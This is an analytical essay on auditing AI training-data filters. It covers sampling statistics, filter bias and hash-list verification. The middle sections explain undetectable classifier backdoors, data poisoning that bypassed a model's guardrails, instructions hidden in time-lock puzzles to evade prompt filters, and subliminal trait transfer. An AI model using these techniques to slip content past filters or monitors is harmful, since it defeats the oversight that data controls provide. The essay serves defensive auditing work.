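If a filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the share of prohibited documents left in the filtered corpus depends on their prevalence before filtering. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the share is 0.00005 / (0.00005 + 0.98901), or about 0.005%. At a prevalence of 2%, it is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9702), or about 0.10%, which is about twenty times as high. An auditor could not tell from the filter's code or weights which of the two corpora the provider has.

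When prohibited material is rare, the residual rate is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the share the filter misses. The false positive rate, f, hardly affects it. Raising f from 1% to 10% in the second corpus moves the residual rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%, although the provider would discard about ten times as many acceptable documents. Uncertainty about recall matters much more, and it multiplies with uncertainty about prevalence. The table shows how many prohibited documents would remain after filtering if the original corpus held 400 million documents, roughly the size of the main Deep Ignorance corpus.

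| | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 95% | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Recall 80% | 80,000 | 1,600,000 |

An auditor who knew only that prevalence and recall fell within these ranges could not tell whether 20,000 or 1.6 million prohibited documents remained.

OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters on the data for gpt-oss, which it says focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. If that data contained more technical biology than GPT-4o's did, the filters would have left a higher share of hazardous text in it, even with the same error rates. Halving some of the biology datasets would have had the opposite effect. Even if OpenAI had published the filters' error rates on GPT-4o's data, an auditor could not have worked out the net effect from those rates alone.

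The provider can narrow the uncertainty by also disclosing q, the share of documents that the filter removes. Because q = pr + (1 − p)f, the auditor can then calculate p = (q − f) / (r − f). In the example, the filter removes about 1.1% of the first corpus and 2.9% of the second, so an auditor who trusted the provider's figure could tell them apart.

However, the estimate is poor when prevalence is low, because nearly everything the filter removes is a false positive. If the auditor knows only that the false positive rate is between 0.5% and 1.8%, a removed share of 1.1% is compatible with any prevalence from zero to about 0.6%. A removed share of 2.9% gives a more useful range, from about 1.2% to 2.5%. Both calculations also assume that the error rates from the auditor's test hold on the provider's corpus, which was not true for the forum posts.

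An auditor cannot tell from the removed share alone how much of the removed data broke the policy. OpenAI's filter for violent and sexual images removed roughly 5% of the DALL·E 2 data, but most of those images did not break its content policy, so the filter correctly removed at most about 2.5% of the dataset. OpenAI knew this only because people had looked at the removed images.

### Side effects that appeared only on real data

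A filter may also remove acceptable material unevenly, and developers have discovered this mainly by running filters on real data. OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. Although the filters examined only the images, they had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

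OpenAI suggested two causes. The classifiers might be biased despite its efforts to prevent this, which an auditor could at least look for with a balanced set of test images. The original data might also show women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even a filter that made no mistakes would remove more images of women. An auditor could not discover that imbalance by examining the filter, because it is in the corpus.

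An auditor can also ask how the remaining images were weighted in training, because the filter's code shows which images stayed but not how much each influenced the model. OpenAI's remedy was to keep the filters but change these weights, so that images of the kinds the filters had thinned out counted several times. The changes for "woman" and "man" then shrank to about 1% in either direction. For the next version, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company made its filters less selective, which enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against women. An auditor who measured only recall would probably have rated the new filters worse.

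Word lists for text have had similar effects. C4's filter used a public list of obscene words from the image company Shutterstock. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that C4's filtering coincided with a drop in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination.

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same text. Two were word lists, three were toxicity classifiers, and two were "quality" filters that keep pages resembling Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl and found the people named in them, about 128,000 mentions per sample. They then sorted these people by gender and origin, using a database derived mainly from Wikidata. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.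 "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
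| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and classifiers consistently affect women most. The pattern is clear for the Shutterstock list, FastText and profanity-check, but the differences for Perspective are negligible. Some of the extra removals may be what the filters' designers wanted. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, though it was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. Without human labels for each sentence, the experiment cannot distinguish justified removals from mistakes.

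The disagreements between filters should worry an auditor more. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but only about 950 sentences appeared in both sets. A provider could truthfully call either one a toxicity classifier. The two word lists also differed. The most common matches for the Shutterstock list were mostly about sex, while those for the HateBase list tended to be about race.

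The quality filters kept more of the sentences flagged by the word lists or toxicity classifiers than random removal would have. The OpenWebText version removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of the flagged ones, compared with 55% under random removal. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of the flagged ones, compared with 85% under random removal. A provider that describes quality filtering as a safety measure might therefore be raising the share of toxic text in its corpus, at least as the word lists and classifiers define it.

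An auditor with a provider's code could run the same kind of experiment, because Common Crawl is public. This would show how much ordinary web text the filter removes, which of its terms account for most of the removals, and whose names disappear. It would be a much better guide to the web portion of the corpus than a few hundred hand-picked documents. It would reveal little about licensed books, scientific papers or users' conversations, where prevalence and the kinds of error may be very different.

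### When part of the specification is secret

Sometimes the provider cannot show the auditor the whole filter. The clearest case is the hash list for finding known images of child sexual abuse. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* explains that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children computes a hash of each image it selects and gives the list of hashes to American cloud companies in confidence. The hashing algorithm is designed so that minor changes to an image do not change its hash. Nobody can easily recover the image, or anything close to it, from the hash.

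An auditor who obtained such a list would see only strings of digits and could not check what they stood for. Somebody could add the hashes of protest photographs to a training filter's list, and the code would look exactly the same. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) recount that when academic researchers and Apple proposed ways to match users' encrypted content against secret lists, civil society groups feared that the matching would soon spread to other content, especially under pressure from foreign governments. A training filter's list could also be incomplete, if the provider used an old copy or left part of it out.

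*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents cryptographic methods that address some of these fears. In private hash matching, a service checks users' encrypted content against a list without revealing the list to users or learning about content that does not match. The methods let outside groups certify that they approve the list, let the service prove that a particular lawful image is not on it, and eventually notify users whose content matched by mistake.

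The first method would probably transfer well to training data. In a simple version, the clearinghouse would publish a signed commitment to its current list, and the provider would prove that its filter used a list matching that commitment. The auditor would learn who had approved the list and which version the provider used, without seeing the hashes. The same arrangement might work for a biology filter whose word list is too hazardous to publish. In that case, a government laboratory would review the terms and sign the commitment.

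A proof that an image is absent could also be useful. A news agency that suspected political filtering could ask about particular photographs, but it would have to know which ones to ask about. Notification is less suited to a training filter, which has no users to notify. Someone would have to discover that the provider had wrongly removed a web page, and the provider would then have to trace the page's owner.

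Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone cannot fully resolve the question of trust in the list. Outside groups still have to decide what belongs on it, and everyone else relies on their judgement. Certification also leaves recall unknown, because a hash list can match only images that somebody has already catalogued. If 40% of the illegal images in a corpus are uncatalogued, even a genuine, up-to-date list will catch at most 60%.

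## Why a complete specification does not show that the filter is safe

If the provider gives the auditor the whole specification, the auditor can work out what the filter would do to any document. But the classifier may still contain hidden behaviour that no practical inspection would reveal. And even if the filter judges every document correctly, the remaining corpus may teach a model something prohibited, because individually harmless documents can be harmful in combination.

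### Hidden behaviour in a learned classifier

The worry about hidden behaviour rests on four premises:

1. The filter relies on a classifier that learned its behaviour from examples.
2. Someone who wants to keep certain documents in the corpus trained the classifier or supplied part of it.
3. That person can build in an exception that no efficient inspection will find.
4. That person can get documents that trigger the exception into the provider's data.

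If all four are true, an auditor could examine every weight, test thousands of documents and still approve a filter that lets chosen documents through. The measured error rates would look normal because the filter would make an exception only for documents with a particular mark.

A dishonest provider has little reason to hide an exception in the filter until an auditor can check that the filter ran on everything, because until then it can simply skip the filter. An outsider might have a stronger motive. O'Brien and colleagues built their classifier on ModernBERT, which others had trained and released. Whoever publishes such a model could plant an exception in it and then post marked pages on the web.

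The fourth premise is realistic, because outsiders have already gotten text into a training set. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

The third premise is more surprising, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved it for some classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They study backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a classifier's decision by altering the input slightly. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that guarantees approval by changing a few digits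 of the requested amount.

Their most general theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist, as most of modern cryptography does. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer its maker chose. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier. No efficient procedure can find an input on which the two classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature.

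An auditor who can only submit documents and see the decisions has no defence against this backdoor. An auditor who can inspect the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to disguise it, but still could not produce a document that triggers the backdoor.

A stronger theorem applies even to auditors who have the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. One kind, which uses random Fourier features, passes the input through many randomly chosen cosine waves, and training determines only how much each wave counts. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look normal but have a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every wave by half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ,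 this changes the sign of every wave and reverses the network's decision.

Distinguishing this network from an honest one is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems to protect data against quantum computers. The theorem applies even if the auditor also sees the training data and the random numbers. The proof for the other kind of network, which uses simple units called ReLUs, assumes that it is hard to find a fully connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

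Neither kind resembles a modern text classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive in a network that starts from random weights and adjusts all of them in training, as ModernBERT did. The third premise is proved for an auditor who can only query the filter, but it is plausible and unproved for one who holds a modern classifier's weights.

How the backdoor gets in also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers who can influence only the labels on training examples cannot keep the trigger rule secret in this way. If a classifier can learn the rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too.

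Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. The attack and the defence both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result does not protect against someone who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers. It also assumes the defender has examples of the trigger, which an auditor would rarely have.

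### Results on prompt and output filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient filter can work. However, the proof is about filters that screen users' prompts to a finished model, or the model's answers.

Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. It shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model that produces harmful output when given certain malicious prompts, and no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones. A malicious prompt looks innocent but hides its instructions in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. In two variants, the attacker either shares a secret key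 with the model or uses a public key associated with it. Then even a slow filter fails, as long as its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A further theorem is that for every language model, there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's outputs. This is true even for filters that run longer than the model.

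Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived. The theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but they do not show that filters fail for any model in use.

None of the theorems applies directly to training data, but two parts of their reasoning do. Ordinary-looking text can hide a message from a fast filter, whether someone sends it as a prompt or posts it on a website. A filter for hundreds of millions of documents also has to use much less compute than the model.

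The harm described in the theorem does not carry over to pre-training. A concealed instruction is dangerous in the theorem because the finished model decodes and follows it. Nothing in the proof suggests that a model in pre-training would solve a puzzle inside a document or learn what the puzzle concealed. The time limit is also less strict in pre-training because nobody is waiting for an answer, so an auditor could re-check a sample of documents with a system as powerful as the model. Extra time would not help against the variants with keys, but those variants require a model that already works with the attacker's key.

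The theorem about answers is most relevant to training data when a corpus includes text written by another model, because the data filter is then an output filter for that model. But "harmful" in the theorem refers to a standard constructed for the proof, and the theorem does not cover what a model trained on the text would learn from it.

### Readable rules, independent classifiers and re-checking

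The first premise no longer holds if a provider filters with rules that people can read, because a word list cannot conceal a signature check. The "strong" filter in Deep Ignorance works this way, but it discards a lot of acceptable text.

The two-stage filter is a reasonable compromise. A backdoor in its classifier could let some documents through, but only ones that the word list had flagged.

The second premise fails if the auditor trains the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a related remedy, in which the trainer proves that it ran the agreed algorithm and the verifier supplies the random numbers. They warn that such proofs require considerably more work than the training, which would be a serious obstacle for a large language model. A filter's classifier is much smaller, so an auditor could probably repeat the training instead.

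The auditor would still have to decide whether to start from a downloaded model or train the classifier from scratch. A classifier built on a downloaded model inherits that model's weights, and further training may not remove a backdoor from them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. A network that didn't change during training would look suspicious, but a subtler version might not. Training from scratch avoids this problem but would probably produce a less accurate classifier.

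If the provider supplies the labelled examples, it could also plant a backdoor through the labels. Kaneko's theorem is mildly reassuring, because it would at least be possible to recover a trigger rule planted this way.

The auditor could also keep the provider's classifier, run a second one beside it, and examine the documents on which they disagree. The two might disagree on a great many documents, as did the two toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier compared, and marked documents could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary disagreements. If the filter removed every document that either classifier flagged, an attacker would have to fool both, but the provider would lose more acceptable text.

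Randomised re-checking targets the third premise. An auditor, or someone the provider allows to see the text, could read a random sample of what the filter kept. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such spot-checks miss behaviour that occurs only on rare inputs. An attacker may need very few documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If a filter let 250 such documents into a corpus of 400 million, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of them.

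The auditor can target the sample better by drawing only from the 34.5 million documents that the word list caught, because a document that avoids every listed term does not need the classifier's exception. This raises the chance of finding at least one of the 250 documents to about 7%, which is still low.

The filter could also re-check each document by classifying several slightly altered copies and averaging the scores. The alterations might destroy a mark hidden in the spacing or punctuation. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging over random noise neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger mark or add error correction, so the auditor should keep the exact alterations secret until the provider has finalised its corpus and classifier.

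### Facts pieced together from hints

Even if the classifier has no backdoor and makes no mistakes, it could still let through documents that are harmful in combination. This argument needs three premises: the filter judges each document separately, what a model learns depends on all its training documents together, and some sets of documents teach a prohibited fact or trait even though each document is acceptable.

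The first premise is true of most filters, including the one in Deep Ignorance, and there is little doubt about the second. The third needs evidence, and most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could work out a censored fact from hints scattered across its training data. In one experiment, the researchers gave five well-known cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements of the distance or direction from these cities to others that were named. The named cities were all at least 2,000 km away so that none would give the answer away, and the researchers added some error to the distances.

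No single statement identified a city, but the model could often identify each city, its country and what people ate there. Across ten training runs, it consistently did better than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. It essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and did not let it reason step by step, so it had probably combined the evidence during training.

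In other experiments, models inferred how biased a coin was from individual tosses and worked out mathematical functions from input-output pairs. The results were unreliable, especially for complicated functions, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Both are weak models by the standards of 2026, so the experiments probably understate what a current model could infer.

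*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that models can also use facts from earlier training data to draw inferences about examples they see later. It also cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training examples supported than from sources that those examples contradicted. How much a model learns from a document may therefore depend on other documents that the filter assessed separately.

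These experiments differ considerably from a biology filter. The model had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to infer that "City 50337" was another name for it. A model trained on a well-filtered corpus would have to reconstruct a laboratory method that its training data didn't describe. That is surely harder, though standard protocols and textbook chemistry may provide much of the necessary information.

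### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often, although it never saw the instruction or the word "cat".

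A filter designed to remove every mention of cats would keep an entire dataset of number lists. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number lists for each animal and the model Qwen2.5-7B. In the best case with the model's standard settings, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and offered a theoretical explanation based on shared starting weights. If transfer always required shared starting weights, a provider could protect itself by avoiding text from close relatives of its own model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this idea on small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted the runs in which a student's preference was stronger than that of every control student, and measured how much stronger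 it was than that of the student's own control.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
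| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was much stronger between copies of the same model, but it also exceeded chance between unrelated models. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also made the student worse at language, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that matched only how often the biased teacher began its answer with each number. This removed any pattern within a list, but the new data still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. At least in Pythia, much of the signal was therefore in how often each number appeared across the dataset, which nobody could detect by reading one list at a time.

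### Selecting from harmless examples

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general explanation of such effects. They represent a behaviour by an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", and a training example by a prompt p and a response r. They then suppose that vectors φ(s) and ψ(p, r), each a list of roughly 10,000 numbers, approximately determine how likely the model is to give the response:

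log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. Subtracting the same expression without the instruction gives each example a score for the behaviour:

log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s) − φ(∅)⟩

The score is positive if the instruction would make the response more likely. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but nearly all have a slightly positive or negative score. Fine-tuning moves the model roughly in the direction of the sum of its examples, so selecting many examples with small positive scores can move the model a long way towards the behaviour.

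Suppose scores in an ordinary dataset average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone selects a subset that averages 0.05. A reader who scored 100 examples from the subset would probably miss the bias, because the average of 100 scores typically varies by 0.1 through chance. Over 10,000 examples, chance variation falls to 0.01, so the bias would be five times as large and easy to detect.

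Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. They kept the examples that scored highest for a chosen behaviour. Training on one subset made a model answer in Spanish, even though the subset contained no Spanish. Other subsets made models favour a certain animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. Some of these effects transferred to models from different families. Aden-Ali and colleagues caution that selection may work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data, where examples tend to be less diverse.

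This should concern an auditor because a filter also selects documents. A provider could, in principle, change a model's behaviour by choosing which acceptable documents its filter removes. Everything left in the corpus would be harmless, and the removals would look like false positives, which are common when the target is rare. The effect would probably be much weaker than in these experiments, because they kept only the highest-scoring examples, while a filter normally keeps most of the corpus.

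The best reply is to test the dataset as a whole. If the auditor has a particular behaviour in mind, the provider could score the corpus for that behaviour and compare the average with that of similar public text. If not, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) may help. It searches for an instruction that would make a model likely to produce the dataset. It first finds a list of numbers to use in place of a written instruction, then asks the model to express the list in words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best.

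On datasets of 10,000 number lists, this method identified the hidden animal in 18 of 20 runs, while standard prompt-search methods never did. It sometimes worked even when a student had not picked up the preference, so it might give an early warning. But Hu and colleagues tested it on small datasets, each with one planted trait, whereas a pre-training corpus mixes text from millions of sources. The method also needs the data, so an auditor who has only the filter cannot use it.

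### From fine-tuning to pre-training

All the experiments on scattered hints, subliminal learning and selection changed models that were already pre-trained. None shows that the same effects occur when a model is trained from scratch on a filtered corpus, and there are reasons to doubt they would be as strong.

The log-linear account assumes that the vectors for examples stay nearly fixed while the model trains. That is reasonable for a short fine-tuning run, but in pre-training the model is still forming those vectors. In lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain that the structure this account relies on is absent from an untrained model and emerges during pre-training.

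Nief and colleagues give another reason for doubt. In their experiments, subliminal learning occurred only when they trained a small add-on to the model (LoRA), and disappeared when fine-tuning updated all the weights, as pre-training does. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Removing the prompt at test time reduced the share of answers mentioning wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential.

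Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of Pythia saved at different points in pre-training. In the experiments with number lists, early copies picked up little from their teachers, and transfer increased sharply in later copies. If pre-training itself behaves similarly, text a model sees near the end could matter most. An auditor would then have particular reason to examine the annealing data, especially any text that other models wrote.

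Dilution should also help the provider. The 10,000 number lists were the student's entire fine-tuning dataset, but would make up only 0.0025% of a corpus of 400 million documents. But the 250 malicious documents in Anthropic's research show that dilution does not protect against every kind of planted behaviour. According to work that Tang and colleagues cite, some planted traits survive filters that check each document separately.

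Deep Ignorance provides the most relevant evidence on removed facts because its models trained on filtered data from the start. Their poor biology scores suggest that they had not reconstructed much of the target subject from the remaining documents. This is good evidence against the third premise, but only for one subject and for models of that size. Larger models may be better at combining hints. An auditor cannot settle the question from the specification alone, because the answer depends on the rest of the corpus and on the model that learns from it.

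## Measuring the filter's errors on data the auditor cannot read

An auditor cannot tell from the specification what the filter left behind, so somebody has to examine the corpus. With 400 million documents, that means reading a random sample, which gives an estimate of how many prohibited documents remain, with a known margin of error. Sampling works well only when prohibited documents are common. The auditor also needs a reader who is allowed to see the sample and will judge it honestly.

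### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reader draws n documents at random from the filtered corpus and finds k that the filter should have removed. The estimated residual rate is k/n. If k is zero, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. When a share ρ of the corpus is prohibited, the chance that all n documents are acceptable is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of ρ at which that chance falls to 5%:

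(1 − ρ)ⁿ = 0.05, so ρ ≈ 3/n

A clean sample of 4,000 documents gives an upper bound of about 0.075% on the share that are prohibited. In a filtered corpus of 410 million documents, up to about 307,000 prohibited ones could remain. To lower the bound to one in a million, or 410 documents, the reader would have to read about three million documents and find none prohibited. At a minute each, that is about 25 years of full-time work for one person. If one prohibited document turned up, the reader would have to read about 4.7 million in total to reach the same bound.

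China's manual check also uses at least 4,000 items, but its 96% pass mark allows 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. A sample that size is large enough to test whether a corpus meets the limit. A corpus with 3.5% prohibited items would pass about 96% of the time, and one with 5% would pass about once in 500 attempts. The weakness is the limit itself, because a 4% rate would mean 16.4 million prohibited documents in a corpus of 410 million.

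These figures assume that the reader draws each document independently. Reading many documents from each of a few files is quicker but much less informative, because documents in the same file often have the same problem. Suppose a provider's filter failed on 300 of 5,000 files. If the reader takes 200 documents from each of 20 random files, there is a 29% chance that none of them come from a failed file. If the reader draws 4,000 documents individually, about 240 will come from failed files. In *AuditLock*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) simulated an extreme case with 50 blocks of 200 records, where all the records in a block had the same value. The 95% intervals that treated the 10,000 records as independent contained the true average only about 10% of the time.

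### Recall needs two samples

To estimate recall, the auditor needs a sample of removed documents as well as a sample of kept ones. Let R be the number of documents the filter removed and K the number it kept. The sample of removed documents gives an estimate of precision, π, and the sample of kept documents gives an estimate of the residual rate, ρ. Then:

recall = Rπ / (Rπ + Kρ)

Suppose a filter removes 4 million documents from a corpus of 410 million. A reader checks 1,000 of the removed documents and finds that 100 were prohibited. Precision is about 10%, and the filter removed roughly 400,000 prohibited documents (plausibly 330,000 to 480,000). The reader then checks 4,000 of the 406 million kept documents and finds none that are prohibited. Up to 304,000 prohibited documents could remain, so recall could be anywhere from 57% to 100%.

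The table shows what larger clean samples would establish, assuming the figure of 400,000 is exact. The last column gives the chance that a very good filter, with 99% recall, would produce a clean sample of that size.

| Kept documents read, all acceptable | Prohibited documents that could remain | Lowest plausible recall | Chance of a clean sample at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 304,000 | 57% | 96% |
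| 20,000 | 61,000 | 87% | 82% |
| 58,000 | 21,000 | 95% | 56% |
| 300,000 | 4,000 | 99% | 5% |

An auditor who wants to show that recall is at least 95% must read 58,000 kept documents and find no prohibited ones. Even if the filter has 99% recall, there is a 44% chance that at least one will appear, and the auditor will then have to read more documents to reach the same conclusion.

This gets worse when prohibited documents are rarer. If only 1% of the removed documents were prohibited, the filter would have caught 40,000. A clean sample of 4,000 kept documents would then be compatible with a recall of 12%, and the auditor would need to sample about 578,000 to show a recall of 95%. Precision stays fairly easy to measure because the removed set is small and contains many of the prohibited documents, while the ones the filter missed are scattered among hundreds of millions of others.

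To improve the odds of finding misses, the auditor can sample more heavily where they are likely, such as among documents that scored just under the threshold, and then weight the results. In Deep Ignorance, the word list sent 34.5 million documents to the classifier. A clean sample of 4,000 from that group would limit the prohibited documents in it to about 26,000. But the other 375 million never reached the classifier, and a clean sample of 4,000 from those would still allow about 281,000. Extra sampling near the threshold cannot find a document that describes a dangerous method without using any listed term, because that document has no score.

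### Errors that two tools share

A cheaper option is to have software read the sample. China's technical check does this for at least 10% of the data, or 41 million documents in a corpus of 410 million. In a sample that large, chance would shift a measured rate of 2% by only about 0.004 percentage points. However, a larger sample does not help find documents that the software cannot recognise. The State Administration for Market Regulation lets inspectors use the same kinds of tool as the filter, so the check may miss the same documents that the filter missed.

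Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 prohibited documents, of which 60,000 are in technical English and 40,000 are in other languages or slang. The filter catches 90% of the technical English and none of the rest, so it removes 54,000 and leaves 46,000. The inspector searches for those 46,000 with a different tool that also catches 90% of the technical English and none of the rest, and finds 5,400. The inspector would conclude that the filter's recall is about 91%, when it is 54%.

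Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals two surveys both missed, based on how many they both found. Each tool catches 54,000 documents in the whole corpus, and 48,600 are caught by both, so the method would estimate the total as 54,000 × 54,000 / 48,600 = 60,000. That corrects for the missed technical English but still leaves out the other 40,000 documents. The method assumes that a document one tool misses is no harder than average for the other to catch, which is unlikely when both look for the same vocabulary.

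An auditor can reduce shared errors by choosing a tool that works differently from the filter, such as a search for text with a similar meaning or a multilingual language model. People who read a random sample can also find material nobody thought to search for, if they understand it.

### Provider staff as readers

The simplest option is to have the provider's own employees read the documents, since they may already have access to the text. To stop the provider from choosing a flattering sample, the auditor can ask it to commit to the corpus cryptographically before the auditor picks the random numbers that select the documents.

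The auditor can test the staff who read the sample by mixing in documents known to be prohibited. If staff flag 90 of 100 planted documents, they probably miss about 10% of the real ones too, so finding 30 real ones would suggest that the sample contains about 33. False alarms are easier to handle, because a second person can reread the few documents that staff flag. This rereading is essential when prohibited material is rare. If staff wrongly flag one acceptable document in 1,000, a sample of 58,000 will produce about 58 false alarms, perhaps alongside only two or three real finds.

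Planting documents works well for checking careless readers, but a dishonest reader may recognise the planted documents, for example because they all come from well-known textbooks, and flag only those. The auditor should therefore choose planted documents that resemble the rest of the corpus, which is difficult without having seen it.

### Illegal images

Even the provider's staff may have no right to view child sexual abuse material. Most American institutions cannot legally view such images to verify them, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Researchers had to work around this restriction in 2023 when they searched for such images in LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion image links and captions. Developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

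Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods. Exact hashes find identical copies of known files, and PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, also matches slightly altered copies. A nearest-neighbour search looks for images that are numerically similar to ones already found, and classifiers score the content of each image. The search and the classifiers can find images that are not on any hash list, and outside parties later verified many new candidates.

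According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images. They reported matches to the American clearinghouse, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. An auditor of a private corpus could divide the work the same way, with the provider running the search and an organisation with legal authority confirming the results.

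The study found 3,226 suspected images, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. Thiel's team had examined more than 32 million entries and called the result "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The search began with links that LAION's own safety classifier had flagged as probably unsafe, so it would probably have missed any illegal image that the classifier missed. For the same reason, nobody can estimate the total in the full dataset by scaling up the 1,008 images.

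LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it, then published a cleaned version in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION (2024) described the new version as cleaned of "known links to suspected CSAM", and list matching cannot establish more than that. With 2,236 such links among 5 billion, a random sample of 4,000 would have had about a 0.2% chance of including even one. A targeted search is the only practical way to find examples of material this rare, but it cannot show how many remain.

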